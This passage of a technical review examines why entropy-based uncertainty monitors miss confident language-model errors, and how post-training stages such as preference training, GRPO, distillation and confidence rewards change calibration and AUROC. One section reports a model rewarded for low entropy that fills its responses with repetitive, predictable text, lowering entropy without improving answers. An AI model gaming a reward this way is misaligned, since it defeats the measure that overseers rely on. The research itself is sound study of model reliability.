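According to *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025), entropy represents uncertainty accurately only if the training data matches the real world perfectly and the model reproduces that data without bias. Neither condition holds. Training text inevitably contains errors and half-truths, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that models would make errors even if their training text were free of errors.

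A monitor that only ranks answers needs much less than this and can work even for a very overconfident model. But it can't use entropy to rank answers that have the same entropy, and the largest group of tied answers often has zero entropy.

### Guesses, learned falsehoods and slips

If a model has learned nothing about the date of a minor battle, it may spread its probability over a dozen plausible years, so its entropy is high and repeated samples disagree. If the training text repeated the same wrong year, the model may put nearly all its probability on that year, so its entropy is low and the samples agree. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models on facts about fictional entities and mixing in false answers. As the share of false data grew, high-confidence errors increased faster when the false answers were concentrated than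 when they were scattered.

TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, contains many questions of the second kind. On these questions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for classifiers trained on the model's internal activations. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) finds that most errors on TruthfulQA persist when the prompt changes, while errors on the medical benchmark Med-HALT look more like random guesses. On TruthfulQA, entropy was significantly related to whether answers stayed consistent across prompts (p < 0.001), but not to whether they were correct (p = 0.063).

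Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for arbitrary errors that vary between samples, whereas *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses it for errors that recur under every rewording of the question.

*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) finds that, across nine Qwen and Llama models, the correct answer had a probability of at least 20% at the decisive token in 16% to 47% of wrong outputs. Entropy has a good chance of flagging these errors because the probability is split between the correct answer and others.

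Models also give some wrong answers with high certainty even though they can produce the right ones. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that Mistral, Llama and Gemma models answered correctly in all six attempts. They then changed the surrounding prompt, for example by adding a child's request for help with a school project. Some answers became wrong, and between 10% and 40% of these new errors exceeded the certainty threshold that best separated correct from wrong answers. Because the models had already answered these questions correctly, neither missing knowledge nor a learned falsehood explains the errors.

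*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, found that even an instruction to be truthful could cause errors. Llama 3.1-8B named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal under an ordinary prompt, but the Arctic fox when told to be truthful and accurate. But high-certainty slips are a small part of all errors. The figures for Mistral-7B on trivia questions imply fewer than one such slip per 100 questions, while the model never gave the right answer to 32 of every 100.

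Some apparent low-entropy errors are not errors, or don't have low entropy. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) describes a real one, in which a model misreads "a third divided by a half" as three divided by a half and keeps answering 6, but it also found cases in which the reference answer was wrong or the judging model rejected a correct answer. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that "I don't know" can have the same low entropy as a confident correct answer. If the grader counts refusals as wrong, these become low-entropy errors too, although no user would mistake them for facts.

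The recorded entropy can also be misleading. *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) reports a token entropy of zero for a small Qwen model that answered "D", but five further samples gave D, A, B, D and C. If "D" had held almost all the probability, as zero entropy implies, nearly every sample would have been "D", so the recorded entropy probably doesn't describe the distribution that produced the samples.

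### Semantic entropy against a correctness probe

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) examines low-entropy errors in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of three sets: TriviaQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedical research) and MedicalQA (open-ended versions of medical multiple-choice questions). For each question, the model gave one answer at a temperature of 0.1, which another language model graded. The researchers computed semantic entropy from ten more answers generated at a temperature of 1.

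They compared semantic entropy with a correctness probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, the numbers that its layers compute while processing text. The probe is a logistic regression that uses the activations at the last token of the prompt, so it predicts whether the answer will be correct before the model has written any of it. The researchers also combined the two scores in a second logistic regression. These are the AUROCs on TriviaQA:

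| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

Semantic entropy is a better detector than the probe for Llama and Ministral, but the probe is better for Qwen. Only 150 questions per model were left for testing, and the gaps between the two detectors are only about 1 to 1.6 standard errors, treating their scores as independent. A new test could therefore change which is better for a given model.

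The distribution of Qwen's scores is more informative than its AUROC. Many of Qwen's answers, both correct and wrong, have a semantic entropy at or near zero. The probe gives these answers a wide range of risk scores, and the wrong ones often score higher.

An AUROC of 0.84 can hide such a cluster. Suppose a model gives 520 correct and 480 wrong answers. The cluster contains 340 of the correct answers and 60 of the wrong ones, all with entropies too close to zero for the monitor to separate them. Entropy ranks the other 180 correct and 420 wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75. The AUROC over all 1,000 answers is still 0.84, because more than half of the pairs it compares combine a correct answer from inside the cluster with a wrong one from outside it, and entropy orders all of these pairs correctly.

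### The floor on the error rate

A selective prediction system answers only when its uncertainty score is below a threshold and otherwise abstains. In the example, the strictest threshold that allows any answers allows all 400 in the cluster, and 60 of those (15%) are wrong. A looser threshold adds answers from a group in which 70% are wrong. As long as error rates rise with entropy, the system cannot get its error rate below 15% without abstaining on everything. Phillips and colleagues call this limit a risk floor.

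If entropy ranked the 600 answers outside the cluster perfectly, the AUROC would rise to 0.92. The system could then give 580 answers, including all the correct ones, but 60 would still be wrong, an error rate of 10%. A hospital that wanted an error rate of at most 5% could not use the system, despite its high AUROC.

Recalibration doesn't remove the floor on the error rate, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. Answering only a random half of the cluster doesn't help either, since about 15% of those answers will still be wrong.

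Drawing more samples can break some of the ties. An answer with a probability of 95% appears in all ten samples 60% of the time, which makes the measured semantic entropy zero. With 100 samples, this would happen less than 1% of the time. But an answer with a probability of 99.9% would still appear in all 100 samples about 90% of the time, so extra sampling helps little with wrong answers this probable.

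Low accuracy forces a system to abstain even if its score ranks answers perfectly, as in Seifi and colleagues' results. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives a general formula for this limit. If a model's overall error rate is μ and the target is α, the share of questions on which it must abstain is at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

In the example, the base error rate μ is 0.48 and the target α is 0.15, so even with a perfect score the model must abstain on 39% of questions. It could then answer 611 questions at an error rate of 15%, compared with only 400 using entropy. The paper also proves that if a score carries no information about errors, as is the case for entropy within the cluster, the only rule that guarantees a target below the base error rate is to abstain on every question.

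### What the probe adds and what it costs

A probe can lower the error-rate floor because it can rank answers that have the same entropy. Suppose it puts 45 of the cluster's 60 errors in the riskier half. The safer half then has 15 errors among 200 answers, an error rate of 7.5% compared with 15% for the whole cluster.

Phillips and colleagues observed such an improvement for Ministral 8B on BioASQ. With entropy-based scores alone, the model could not get its error rate below 15% while still answering a meaningful share of questions, but it could when the probe was added. They also set thresholds for target error rates from 5% to 30% and measured how far the actual error rates were from the targets. Adding the probe cut the average gap from 18.7 to 7.0 percentage points for negative log-likelihood, but only from 7.1 to 6.1 points for semantic entropy, the better entropy measure.

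AUROC is a poor guide to the benefit of combining the probe with semantic entropy. On BioASQ, adding the probe lowered Ministral's AUROC from 0.811 to 0.791 but improved, on average, the trade-off between error rate and share of questions answered. On TriviaQA, the combination raised Qwen's AUROC and improved its trade-off, but the average gap between target and actual error rates grew from 4.5 to 7.7 percentage points. Chance may explain part of this increase, because the researchers set each threshold using only 150 answers. If the system accepts 60 of them and three are wrong, the observed error rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 14%.

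Combining semantic entropy with the probe works worst on MedicalQA, where the models answer only 17% to 23% of questions correctly, so the 700 answers that train each probe include only about 120 to 160 correct ones. For Ministral, semantic entropy alone has an AUROC of 0.772, the probe alone 0.569, and the combination 0.628. The combination may do worse than semantic entropy alone because its weights are fitted on the same answers that trained the probe. The probe looks more accurate on those answers than on new ones, so it can get too much weight. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge this bias but consider it mild.

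The probe's main drawback is that it needs many graded answers. For each model and question set, the researchers used 700 to train the probe, 150 to set the threshold and 150 to test the result. One model may get a question right that another gets wrong, so each model's answers had to be graded separately, which meant 12,000 graded answers for four models and three question sets. An entropy threshold also needs some graded answers, but not the 700 for training. The probe adds almost no computation, but it requires access to the model's activations, so customers of most commercial services can't use it.

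Ma and colleagues propose semantic energy, a score that needs no labels and depends on the overall level of the logits. Entropy contains no information about this level, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. On questions where all samples agreed and semantic entropy was therefore no better than chance, semantic energy had AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.67, a modest improvement. Ma and colleagues caution that the standard training objective doesn't fix the level of the logits, so this level may not reflect uncertainty.

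### Low-entropy errors in different families

The error rate among a model's most confident answers gives a rough idea of its risk floor. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five instruction-tuned models about 22,000 factual questions and counted the answers whose geometric mean token probability was at least 0.95. The last column is calculated from their counts.

| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Near-certain answers | Share of these that were wrong |
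|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38% | 6,908 | 26% |
| Mistral-7B | 42% | 5,499 | 25% |
| Qwen3-14B | 43% | 8,788 | 23% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 46% | 5,592 | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 48% | 5,326 | 11% |

More accurate models have lower error rates among their near-certain answers, but accuracy alone is unlikely to explain the pattern. Llama 3.1-8B is only about two percentage points more accurate than Qwen3-14B, yet its near-certain answers are wrong less than half as often. The exact shares are uncertain, because another count in the same paper gives 924 near-certain errors for Qwen3-8B instead of 1,768. Across the instruction-tuned models, 68% of the near-certain errors recurred identically in repeated samples, so semantic entropy would miss most of them too. Base models made far fewer such errors, which suggests that post-training can lower the entropy of wrong answers.

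In Ma and colleagues' results for semantic entropy, when all of Qwen3-8B's samples for a question agreed, the answer was wrong 44% of the time on a Chinese factual benchmark and 25% of the time on TriviaQA. For Baidu's ERNIE-21B-A3B, the rates were 23% and 14%. The AUROCs over all questions were much closer. Qwen3-8B scored 0.72 on the Chinese benchmark and 0.70 on TriviaQA, and ERNIE scored 0.77 and 0.75. One model's risk floor can therefore be almost twice another's when their AUROCs differ by only about 0.05.

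Low-entropy errors may also explain why entropy doesn't always predict correct answers better in larger models. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 answers to each question from Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. As models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but errors repeated in every sample stayed about as common or became slightly more common, so repeated errors made up a growing share of the total.

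Suppose a small model makes 30 varying errors, which semantic entropy detects with an AUROC of 0.9, and 10 repeated ones, for which the AUROC is 0.5. The overall AUROC is the average over all 40 errors, or 0.80. If a larger model makes only 10 varying errors and the same 10 repeated ones, its AUROC is 0.70, so entropy predicts its errors less well even though it makes half as many.

Tan and colleagues found AUROCs between 0.36 and 0.54 for semantic entropy on repeated errors. Such low scores were almost inevitable because they selected errors on which all samples agreed. The other methods also did worse, which is more informative. When trained and tested on the same dataset, probes had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 on repeated errors, compared with 0.86 to 0.96 on varying ones. Probes on the activations of the model that made the error can therefore detect some repeated errors, but not all.

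Which family looks worst depends on how one measures confidence. Xu and colleagues counted the errors in which a model was more confident than in its average correct answer. On TriviaQA, these are the shares of all errors:

| Model | Confidence from token probability | Confidence from agreement between samples |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 26% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21% | 32% |
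| Llama 3.3-70B | 32% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23% | 42% |

The order of the three small models reverses between the two columns. A monitor based on token probability would miss the largest share of errors in Mistral, and one based on repeated sampling would miss the largest share in Qwen. When confidence is measured by agreement between samples, both large models have a higher share of confident errors than their smaller relatives, as Tan and colleagues' results would suggest. The pattern is weaker when confidence is measured by token probability. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, wrong answers from Gemma 2 27B were also about as certain as those from the 9B model, or slightly more certain.

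Repeated errors differ a great deal between models, so a second model can help find them. Llama 3.1-70B consistently repeated an error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B did. Tan and colleagues had a second model process each answer and trained another probe on its activations. Combining the two probes raised the AUROC on repeated errors from 0.79 to 0.87 for Llama 3.1-8B on science questions, and from 0.85 to 0.93 for Qwen2.5-14B on trivia. Xu and colleagues instead accepted an answer only if other models endorsed it. With the strictest rule, Mistral-7B's high-confidence errors fell from 14.6% of all questions to 1.3%, but its correct answers also fell, from 54% to 30%.

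## How training changes the link

On the factual questions in the previous section, base models assigned near-certain probability to far fewer wrong answers than instruction-tuned models did. Part of the difference between models may therefore arise after pretraining, when developers replace the goal of predicting text with other goals. Two models of the same size could differ in how well entropy predicts their errors if they were trained differently.

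### Why pretraining favours calibrated probabilities

In pretraining, a model assigns probabilities to the next token of a text and incurs a loss of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. Suppose sentences of a certain kind continue with "Paris" 60% of the time and "Lyon" 40% of the time. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of p and "Lyon" the rest, its average loss is

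−0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p)

If one of two possible answers is correct 60% of the time, a model's average cross-entropy loss is 0.67 nats when it gives that answer a probability of 0.6, 0.70 at 0.7 and 1.85 at 0.99. The loss is lowest when the probability equals the true frequency, so training on it pushes an overconfident model back towards that frequency. Statisticians call a loss with this property proper.

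Most answers have several tokens and can be worded in several ways, so calibrated token probabilities don't guarantee calibrated answers. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain when calibration can extend to meanings. They sample many answers to a question, group them by meaning, as in semantic entropy, and take the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Suppose this share is 70% on questions where the largest group is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every answer in that group by 0.64, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one, would reduce the share to 60% and lower the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no such adjustment can lower its loss.

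The rest of their argument is less rigorous. They assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy to learn. This improvement should be easy to learn only if the model can predict, before its first token, how often its answers will have each meaning. It can plausibly do so when asked for the capital of France, but not when asked for a long calculation whose result depends on steps it hasn't written yet.

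### When calibration over meanings appears and breaks

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in over 650 evaluations of models from four families, with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions, and sampled 50 answers to each question. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a few words or a sentence, and their calibration error did not depend on size. Kadavath and colleagues found better calibration in larger base models, but they measured it on multiple-choice questions with lettered options.

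Base models lost this calibration on mathematics when they reasoned step by step. They became underconfident on GSM8K, where the most common answer was almost always right even when it made up much less than 100% of the samples. The researchers also trained small add-on modules for Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of a model's own answers from the question alone. As the theory predicts, the models were well calibrated where these predictions were accurate.

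Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. If base models from all families are about equally well calibrated, family differences in calibration must arise mainly from later training or from how a model answers. This doesn't explain differences in AUROC, because two perfectly calibrated models can still differ widely in how well their confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. The theory also guarantees nothing about questions that are untypical of the training text, such as those about common misconceptions in TruthfulQA.

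### Instruction tuning and preference training

Instruction tuning normally uses the same loss as pretraining, but trains the model to match the frequencies in a collection of example replies. This can lower entropy in two ways. If every reply follows the same format, the model's wording varies less, and the remaining entropy may be a better guide to errors. But if the replies confidently state facts that the model never learned, it may learn to answer similar questions with the same confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier research that identified instruction tuning and synthetic training data as the main drivers of miscalibration.

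Preference training uses a different objective. It rewards replies that people, or a model trained to imitate their judgements, prefer, and penalises movement away from the starting model. The ideal result gives each reply y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Here π₀(y) is the reply's original probability, r(y) is its reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes this process as redistributing probability within the pretrained distribution.

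Suppose a model can give two replies with different dates for a treaty, each with a probability of 50%. Raters prefer the style of the first reply, so its reward is 0.2 higher. With β = 0.1, training multiplies its odds by e², or about 7.4, which raises its probability to 88%. Entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.37, although training has added no evidence about the date. The same fall is justified if raters can recognise the correct date and reward it.

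Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base model Mistral-7B with two versions trained from it, one with instruction tuning only and one that also went through direct preference optimization, a common form of preference training. The preference-trained version was clearly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This is the clearest evidence about the effect of a single training stage, but it covers only one model lineage and doesn't include AUROC.

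*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compares Llama 2's base model with its chat version, which Meta trained on human preferences. The base model was already well calibrated on a single phrasing of a question, so varying the phrasing did little to improve its calibration. The chat model's answers depended more on the phrasing. Sampling repeatedly from one prompt can therefore make a chat model look more certain than sampling from several prompts with the same meaning would.

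Developers' choice of benchmarks may add to the problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Training a model to score well on them therefore favours guessing over abstaining.

### Reinforcement learning on checked answers

In mathematics and programming, software can check a model's answer and give a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO, a widely used training method, samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each reward r with the group's mean m and standard deviation σ:

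A = (r − m) / σ

Training makes answers more likely when their advantage A is positive and less likely when it is negative. If six of eight answers are correct, A is 0.58 for each correct answer and −1.73 for each wrong one. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the group provides no signal. This training is therefore least able to correct errors that a model repeats in every sample, which semantic entropy also cannot detect.

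*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that the reward depends only on correctness, so a wrong answer gets the same reward whether the model gave it a probability of 51% or 99%. In standard GRPO, every token in an answer also has the same advantage, A. If a solution reaches the right result despite a mistaken step, training therefore makes that step more likely along with the correct ones.

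Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that overconfidence follows from the training objective. They state that any optimal model puts all its probability on one correct solution. This claim is too strong. A model that divides its probability between two correct solutions also earns the full reward, so the objective permits a collapse to zero entropy but does not require it.

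Their experiment is more informative. They applied GRPO to Qwen3-8B with thinking off, a model that had already been through post-training. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. These are the results before and after training, with separate training runs for mathematics and code:

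| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.7% | 90.4% | 0.743 | 0.726 |
| AIME 2024 | 27.5% | 42.5% | 0.750 | 0.736 |
| AIME 2025 | 20.0% | 29.2% | 0.796 | 0.742 |
| AMC 2023 | 63.2% | 76.1% | 0.832 | 0.850 |
| AMC 2024 | 49.4% | 63.9% | 0.759 | 0.693 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 22.8% | 32.0% | 0.634 | 0.693 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 19.6% | 27.8% | 0.659 | 0.788 |
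| HumanEval+ | 90.2% | 94.4% | 0.802 | 0.821 |

On the five mathematics benchmarks, the average AUROC falls from 0.776 to 0.749. (The paper gives the first average as 0.796, but its five figures average 0.776.) AIME has only 30 problems a year, so much of this small decline could be due to chance. AUROC rises on all three code benchmarks, although the table doesn't label which kind of confidence was used. Training on checked answers thus made the model much more confident without consistently weakening the link. A fixed threshold would still fail after training, because nearly all the confidence scores have moved into a narrow range near 1.

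Calibration error on mathematics fell from 0.311 to 0.248, mostly because accuracy rose closer to confidence. A second measure, which covers only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Under the paper's formula, this measure can't exceed calibration error, but it often does in the results, so the published values probably average over the overconfident bins alone. If so, the model became more overconfident where it was already overconfident.

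With thinking off, Qwen3-8B's token probabilities have a starting AUROC of 0.743 on MATH-500, far above the 0.57 that Memoli Buffa and Del Corro found for the model's mean entropy on MATH. The statistics and problems aren't identical, but the gap makes it more likely that Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's settings caused much of the weakness in their result.

Developers can also change the training objective. CCGSPG, which adjusts GRPO according to token-based confidence, reached an average AUROC of 0.815 on the mathematics benchmarks, compared with 0.749 for ordinary GRPO. Its accuracy was lower, at 57.6% compared with 60.4% for GRPO.

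### Distillation

Distillation often uses the same loss as pretraining, which trains the student model to match how often the teacher gives each answer, whether or not those answers are correct. If the teacher wrongly names Sydney as Australia's capital in 90% of its answers, a student that imitates it perfectly will also give Sydney a probability of 90%. If the developer keeps only the teacher's most likely answer, the student is trained only on Sydney, and its entropy on that question approaches zero.

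In distillation, removing the teacher's wrong answers from the training data avoids teaching the student those errors. But the student may still learn to answer confidently on topics that only the teacher knows well, which makes its entropy a worse predictor of correctness. Distillation can also make entropy a better predictor if the student learns to write long solutions that consider alternatives, because its uncertainty can then show at more points in the output. The effect depends on how the developer samples and selects the teacher's output.

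### Qwen3 with size held fixed

Besides the 4B and 8B models, Tao and colleagues tested the base, chat and thinking variants of four other sizes of Qwen3. The table gives AUROC and ECE for token-probability uncertainty. The largest of the six, Qwen3-30B-A3B, uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token.

| Model | AUROC: base | AUROC: chat | AUROC: thinking | ECE: base | ECE: chat | ECE: thinking |
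|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.575 | 0.570 | 0.713 | 0.546 | 0.579 | 0.375 |
| 1.7B | 0.560 | 0.616 | 0.786 | 0.435 | 0.539 | 0.224 |
| 4B | 0.573 | 0.654 | 0.808 | 0.324 | 0.418 | 0.142 |
| 8B | 0.565 | 0.572 | 0.785 | 0.310 | 0.363 | 0.072 |
| 14B | 0.595 | 0.700 | 0.809 | 0.270 | 0.292 | 0.090 |
| 30B-A3B | 0.558 | 0.733 | 0.791 | 0.253 | 0.269 | 0.080 |

The base models' AUROCs stay between 0.56 and 0.60, although their accuracy rises from 28% to 60%. In thinking mode, AUROCs range from 0.71 to 0.81, and even the 0.6B model scores higher than every base model and all but one of the chat models. At any given size, AUROC varies more between variants than it does across all sizes of the base model.

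The 8B model trails the 4B model by 0.008 in the base versions, 0.082 in chat mode and 0.023 in thinking mode. Pretraining alone therefore doesn't explain the dip at 8B, although both base models are so close to chance that a gap had little room to appear. Chat and thinking mode use the same parameters, so the dip is a property of the model's chat-mode responses rather than of everything it has learned.

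The 4B model allows an unusually clear comparison because its accuracy hardly changes with post-training (52.6% as a base model and 52.9% in chat mode). If both versions are overconfident in every bin, average confidence is about 85% for the base model and 95% in chat mode. Chat training made the model's confidence less accurate on average but raised AUROC from 0.573 to 0.654.

A uniform increase in confidence can't produce that improvement, so post-training must have changed which answers have the lowest confidence. A plausible reason is that a base model's token probabilities reflect the many ways to word an explanation, while a chat model's fixed style removes some of that variation. Measuring uncertainty only at the answer letter would test this. Selection may also contribute, since Tao and colleagues dropped responses in the wrong format, and base and chat models probably got the format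 wrong on different questions.

Results from two other groups of models also suggest that training affects the link. Entropy predicts correct answers with an AUROC of 0.628 in Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, compared with 0.539 in Llama 3.1-8B, although the Nvidia model is less accurate (40.1% against 44.9%). Judging by its name, Nvidia seems to have built it on the Llama model. If so, further training strengthened the link while lowering accuracy, but it isn't clear from the name which part of that training was responsible. A 4B Nemotron model has an even higher AUROC, 0.662.

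Microsoft's Phi-4-mini has an AUROC of 0.654 in its instruction-tuned version and 0.751 in its reasoning version. But the larger Phi-4-reasoning reaches only 0.640, despite an accuracy of 91.5%, so training a model to reason doesn't guarantee a strong link between entropy and correctness.

### Why another study finds that instruction tuning does harm

Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) seem to find the opposite in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*. They tested 15 base models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Falcon families, along with their instruction-tuned counterparts. The models had 1 to 13 billion parameters and had to answer immediately, without an explanation. On multiple-choice questions, calibration was significantly worse after instruction tuning for many of the uncertainty measures.

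The choice of metric explains most of the conflict. Tao and colleagues write that post-training lowers ECE with all three of their methods, but in their tables, ECE for token-probability uncertainty is higher in chat mode at all six sizes. ECE does fall for the models' stated confidence. Both studies therefore find that post-training worsens the calibration of token probabilities on multiple-choice questions. Moore and colleagues don't report AUROC, so their results can't contradict the rise in AUROC that Tao and colleagues found at five of the six sizes.

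Some of the calibration errors in Moore and colleagues' study also depend on how they scaled entropy. One of their measures divides entropy by its maximum over the whole vocabulary. With about 130,000 tokens, a model split evenly between four options has an entropy of 1.39 out of 11.8. This counts as 88% confidence, even though the model is only guessing. A change in ECE on this scale is weak evidence of whether high entropy identifies wrong answers.

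The effect of instruction tuning also depends on the task. Moore and colleagues gave the models the same 421 general-knowledge questions with and without answer options. Without options, some uncertainty measures became better calibrated after tuning, although the tuned models answered fewer questions correctly. The harm they found is therefore clearest when the model has to choose a lettered option.

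Answer format could affect AUROC, since a one-letter reply has no explanation in which uncertainty can appear. But calibration worsens both with immediate letters and with short explanations, so format isn't needed to explain that result. In Plaut and colleagues' chat models, probabilities remained useful after post-training even when the models answered immediately. AUROCs for Moore and colleagues' 15 pairs would show whether the improvement in ranking extends beyond Qwen3. If AUROC fell in those pairs, answer format and model family would become the main candidates for explaining the difference.

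### What happens when training rewards confidence

Some developers have tried to train models without an answer key by rewarding confidence, or agreement with the most common of several sampled answers. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that such rewards sharpen the model's initial distribution. If the majority answer has a probability of p and receives a reward of 1, while all others receive 0, the ideal update is

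p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This is the same kind of reweighting that can improve calibration in pretraining, but here the factor doesn't depend on how often the answer is right.

Suppose a model gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time, and β is 1. One full update raises A to 80%, a second to 92% and a third to 97%, while entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.14 over the three updates. Accuracy on this question rises from 60% to 97% if A is correct, but if B is correct it falls from 40% to 3% and the model now makes a low-entropy error. Each step of real training makes only part of a full update, but He et al. prove that training still converges on the initial majority answer if that answer remains the majority and each step makes it more likely.

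Sharpening need not change the ranking of questions. If the model gives its preferred answer to another question 90% of the time, the same three updates raise that to 99.5%, which is still above the first question's 97%. But a monitor that samples ten answers can no longer detect much of the difference. Before training, all ten samples agree less than 1% of the time on the first question and 35% of the time on the second. After training, they agree 72% and 95% of the time. Semantic entropy is then usually zero for both questions, which creates the ties that raise a monitor's minimum error rate.

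He and colleagues tested the effect by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 mathematics problems. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's existing preference, whether right or wrong. In the other three, the preferred answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

On a training set of about 17,000 problems, the same rewards at first worked as well as training with true answers. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. When rewards were based directly on entropy, the model filled its responses with repetitive, highly predictable text, which lowered its average entropy without improving its answers. Low entropy is therefore much weaker evidence of correctness in a model that has been rewarded for it.

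Rewarding confidence can still help when the model's first preferences are mostly right. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) rewarded a large gap between the two most likely tokens and reported better calibration without losing accuracy. Its tests included GSM8K and easy science questions, where a model's preferred answer is often correct. He et al. also saw no collapse when they trained on 128 or fewer problems.

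### Comparisons by family, training stage and size

If sharpening helps only when confidence and correctness already agree, we should be able to learn something about that agreement from how long a model trains before its accuracy collapses. He et al. compared this time across 11 models from the Qwen and Llama families, using majority agreement as the reward. They tracked reward accuracy, the share of responses for which this reward matches a check against the true answer.

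Reward accuracy was close to zero by step 200 for the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B, but stayed above 0.8 throughout for a Qwen model of the same size distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. This fits the idea that distillation can improve the agreement between confidence and correctness. But reward accuracy can also be high because a model's answers vary widely, since most answers outside the majority are then wrong and rightly receive no reward.

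The base model Llama 3.1-8B failed by step 40, while an instruction-tuned version improved at first and collapsed later. He et al. attribute Qwen's greater stability to its architecture. However, the Qwen models in this comparison have 1.5 billion parameters and the Llama models have 8 billion, and the two families also differ in training data.

Size could be part of the explanation, because smaller models lasted longer in both of the other comparisons. Qwen3-1.7B outlasted Qwen3-4B, and a 3B model from the Llama-based OctoThinker series outlasted the 8B version by about 40 steps. He and colleagues suggest that larger models respond more strongly to faulty rewards. This apparent size inversion concerns how fast a model changes during training, not how well its entropy ranks errors beforehand. Among the Qwen3 base models, the versions He and colleagues trained, AUROC is about equal at 1.7B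 and 4B.

Training stage had different effects in the Qwen2.5 and Llama families. The general instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model, like the base model, reached near-total agreement among its answers by about step 180, while the mathematics-specialised and distilled versions did not. Among the Llama models, Meta's instruction-tuned release went longest without reaching near-total agreement. The word "instruct" in a model's name therefore doesn't reliably indicate how training affected its confidence.

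### How much of the family differences training can explain

The effects of training are large enough to account for many of the differences between families. At a fixed size, Qwen3's AUROC is 0.14 to 0.24 higher in thinking mode than in the base model, while the AUROCs of the five chat models with accuracies between 72% and 73% differed by at most 0.11. The effect of chat training also varies within one family, from almost nothing for Qwen3-8B to 0.175 for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

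It is much harder to say which part of training is responsible. A released base model and its chat version usually differ by several training stages, and developers seldom publish the full data, rewards and settings for each. Nakkiran and colleagues knew so little about training that they used accuracy as a stand-in for scale. A weak link in one family could come from its preference training, its distillation data or its pretraining text, and comparisons of finished models can't separate these causes.

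Researchers could run a better test on models whose intermediate post-training versions are public. They could give the base model and each successive version the same questions in the same answer format, and measure AUROC for each. The Mistral-7B comparison comes closest to this design, but it measures only calibration. Repeating it with AUROC in several model families would show whether a given training stage consistently strengthens or weakens the link.

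## Architecture, tokenizers and neurons that regulate entropy

Models in the same family usually share a tokenizer and an architecture as well as a training recipe. The architecture includes how the network turns its internal numbers into probabilities. These design choices can raise or lower entropy across a whole family, but they affect how well entropy predicts a model's correct answers only if they change how its answers rank by entropy.

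### How the tokenizer changes sums and means

A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary has more long entries, so it splits the same text into fewer tokens. Suppose two models give the same answer the same overall probability, with a negative log-likelihood of 6. If the answer takes 20 tokens in one model and 30 in the other, the mean negative log-likelihood per token is 0.30 in the first and 0.20 in the second, and a threshold of 0.25 flags only the first model's answer as uncertain.

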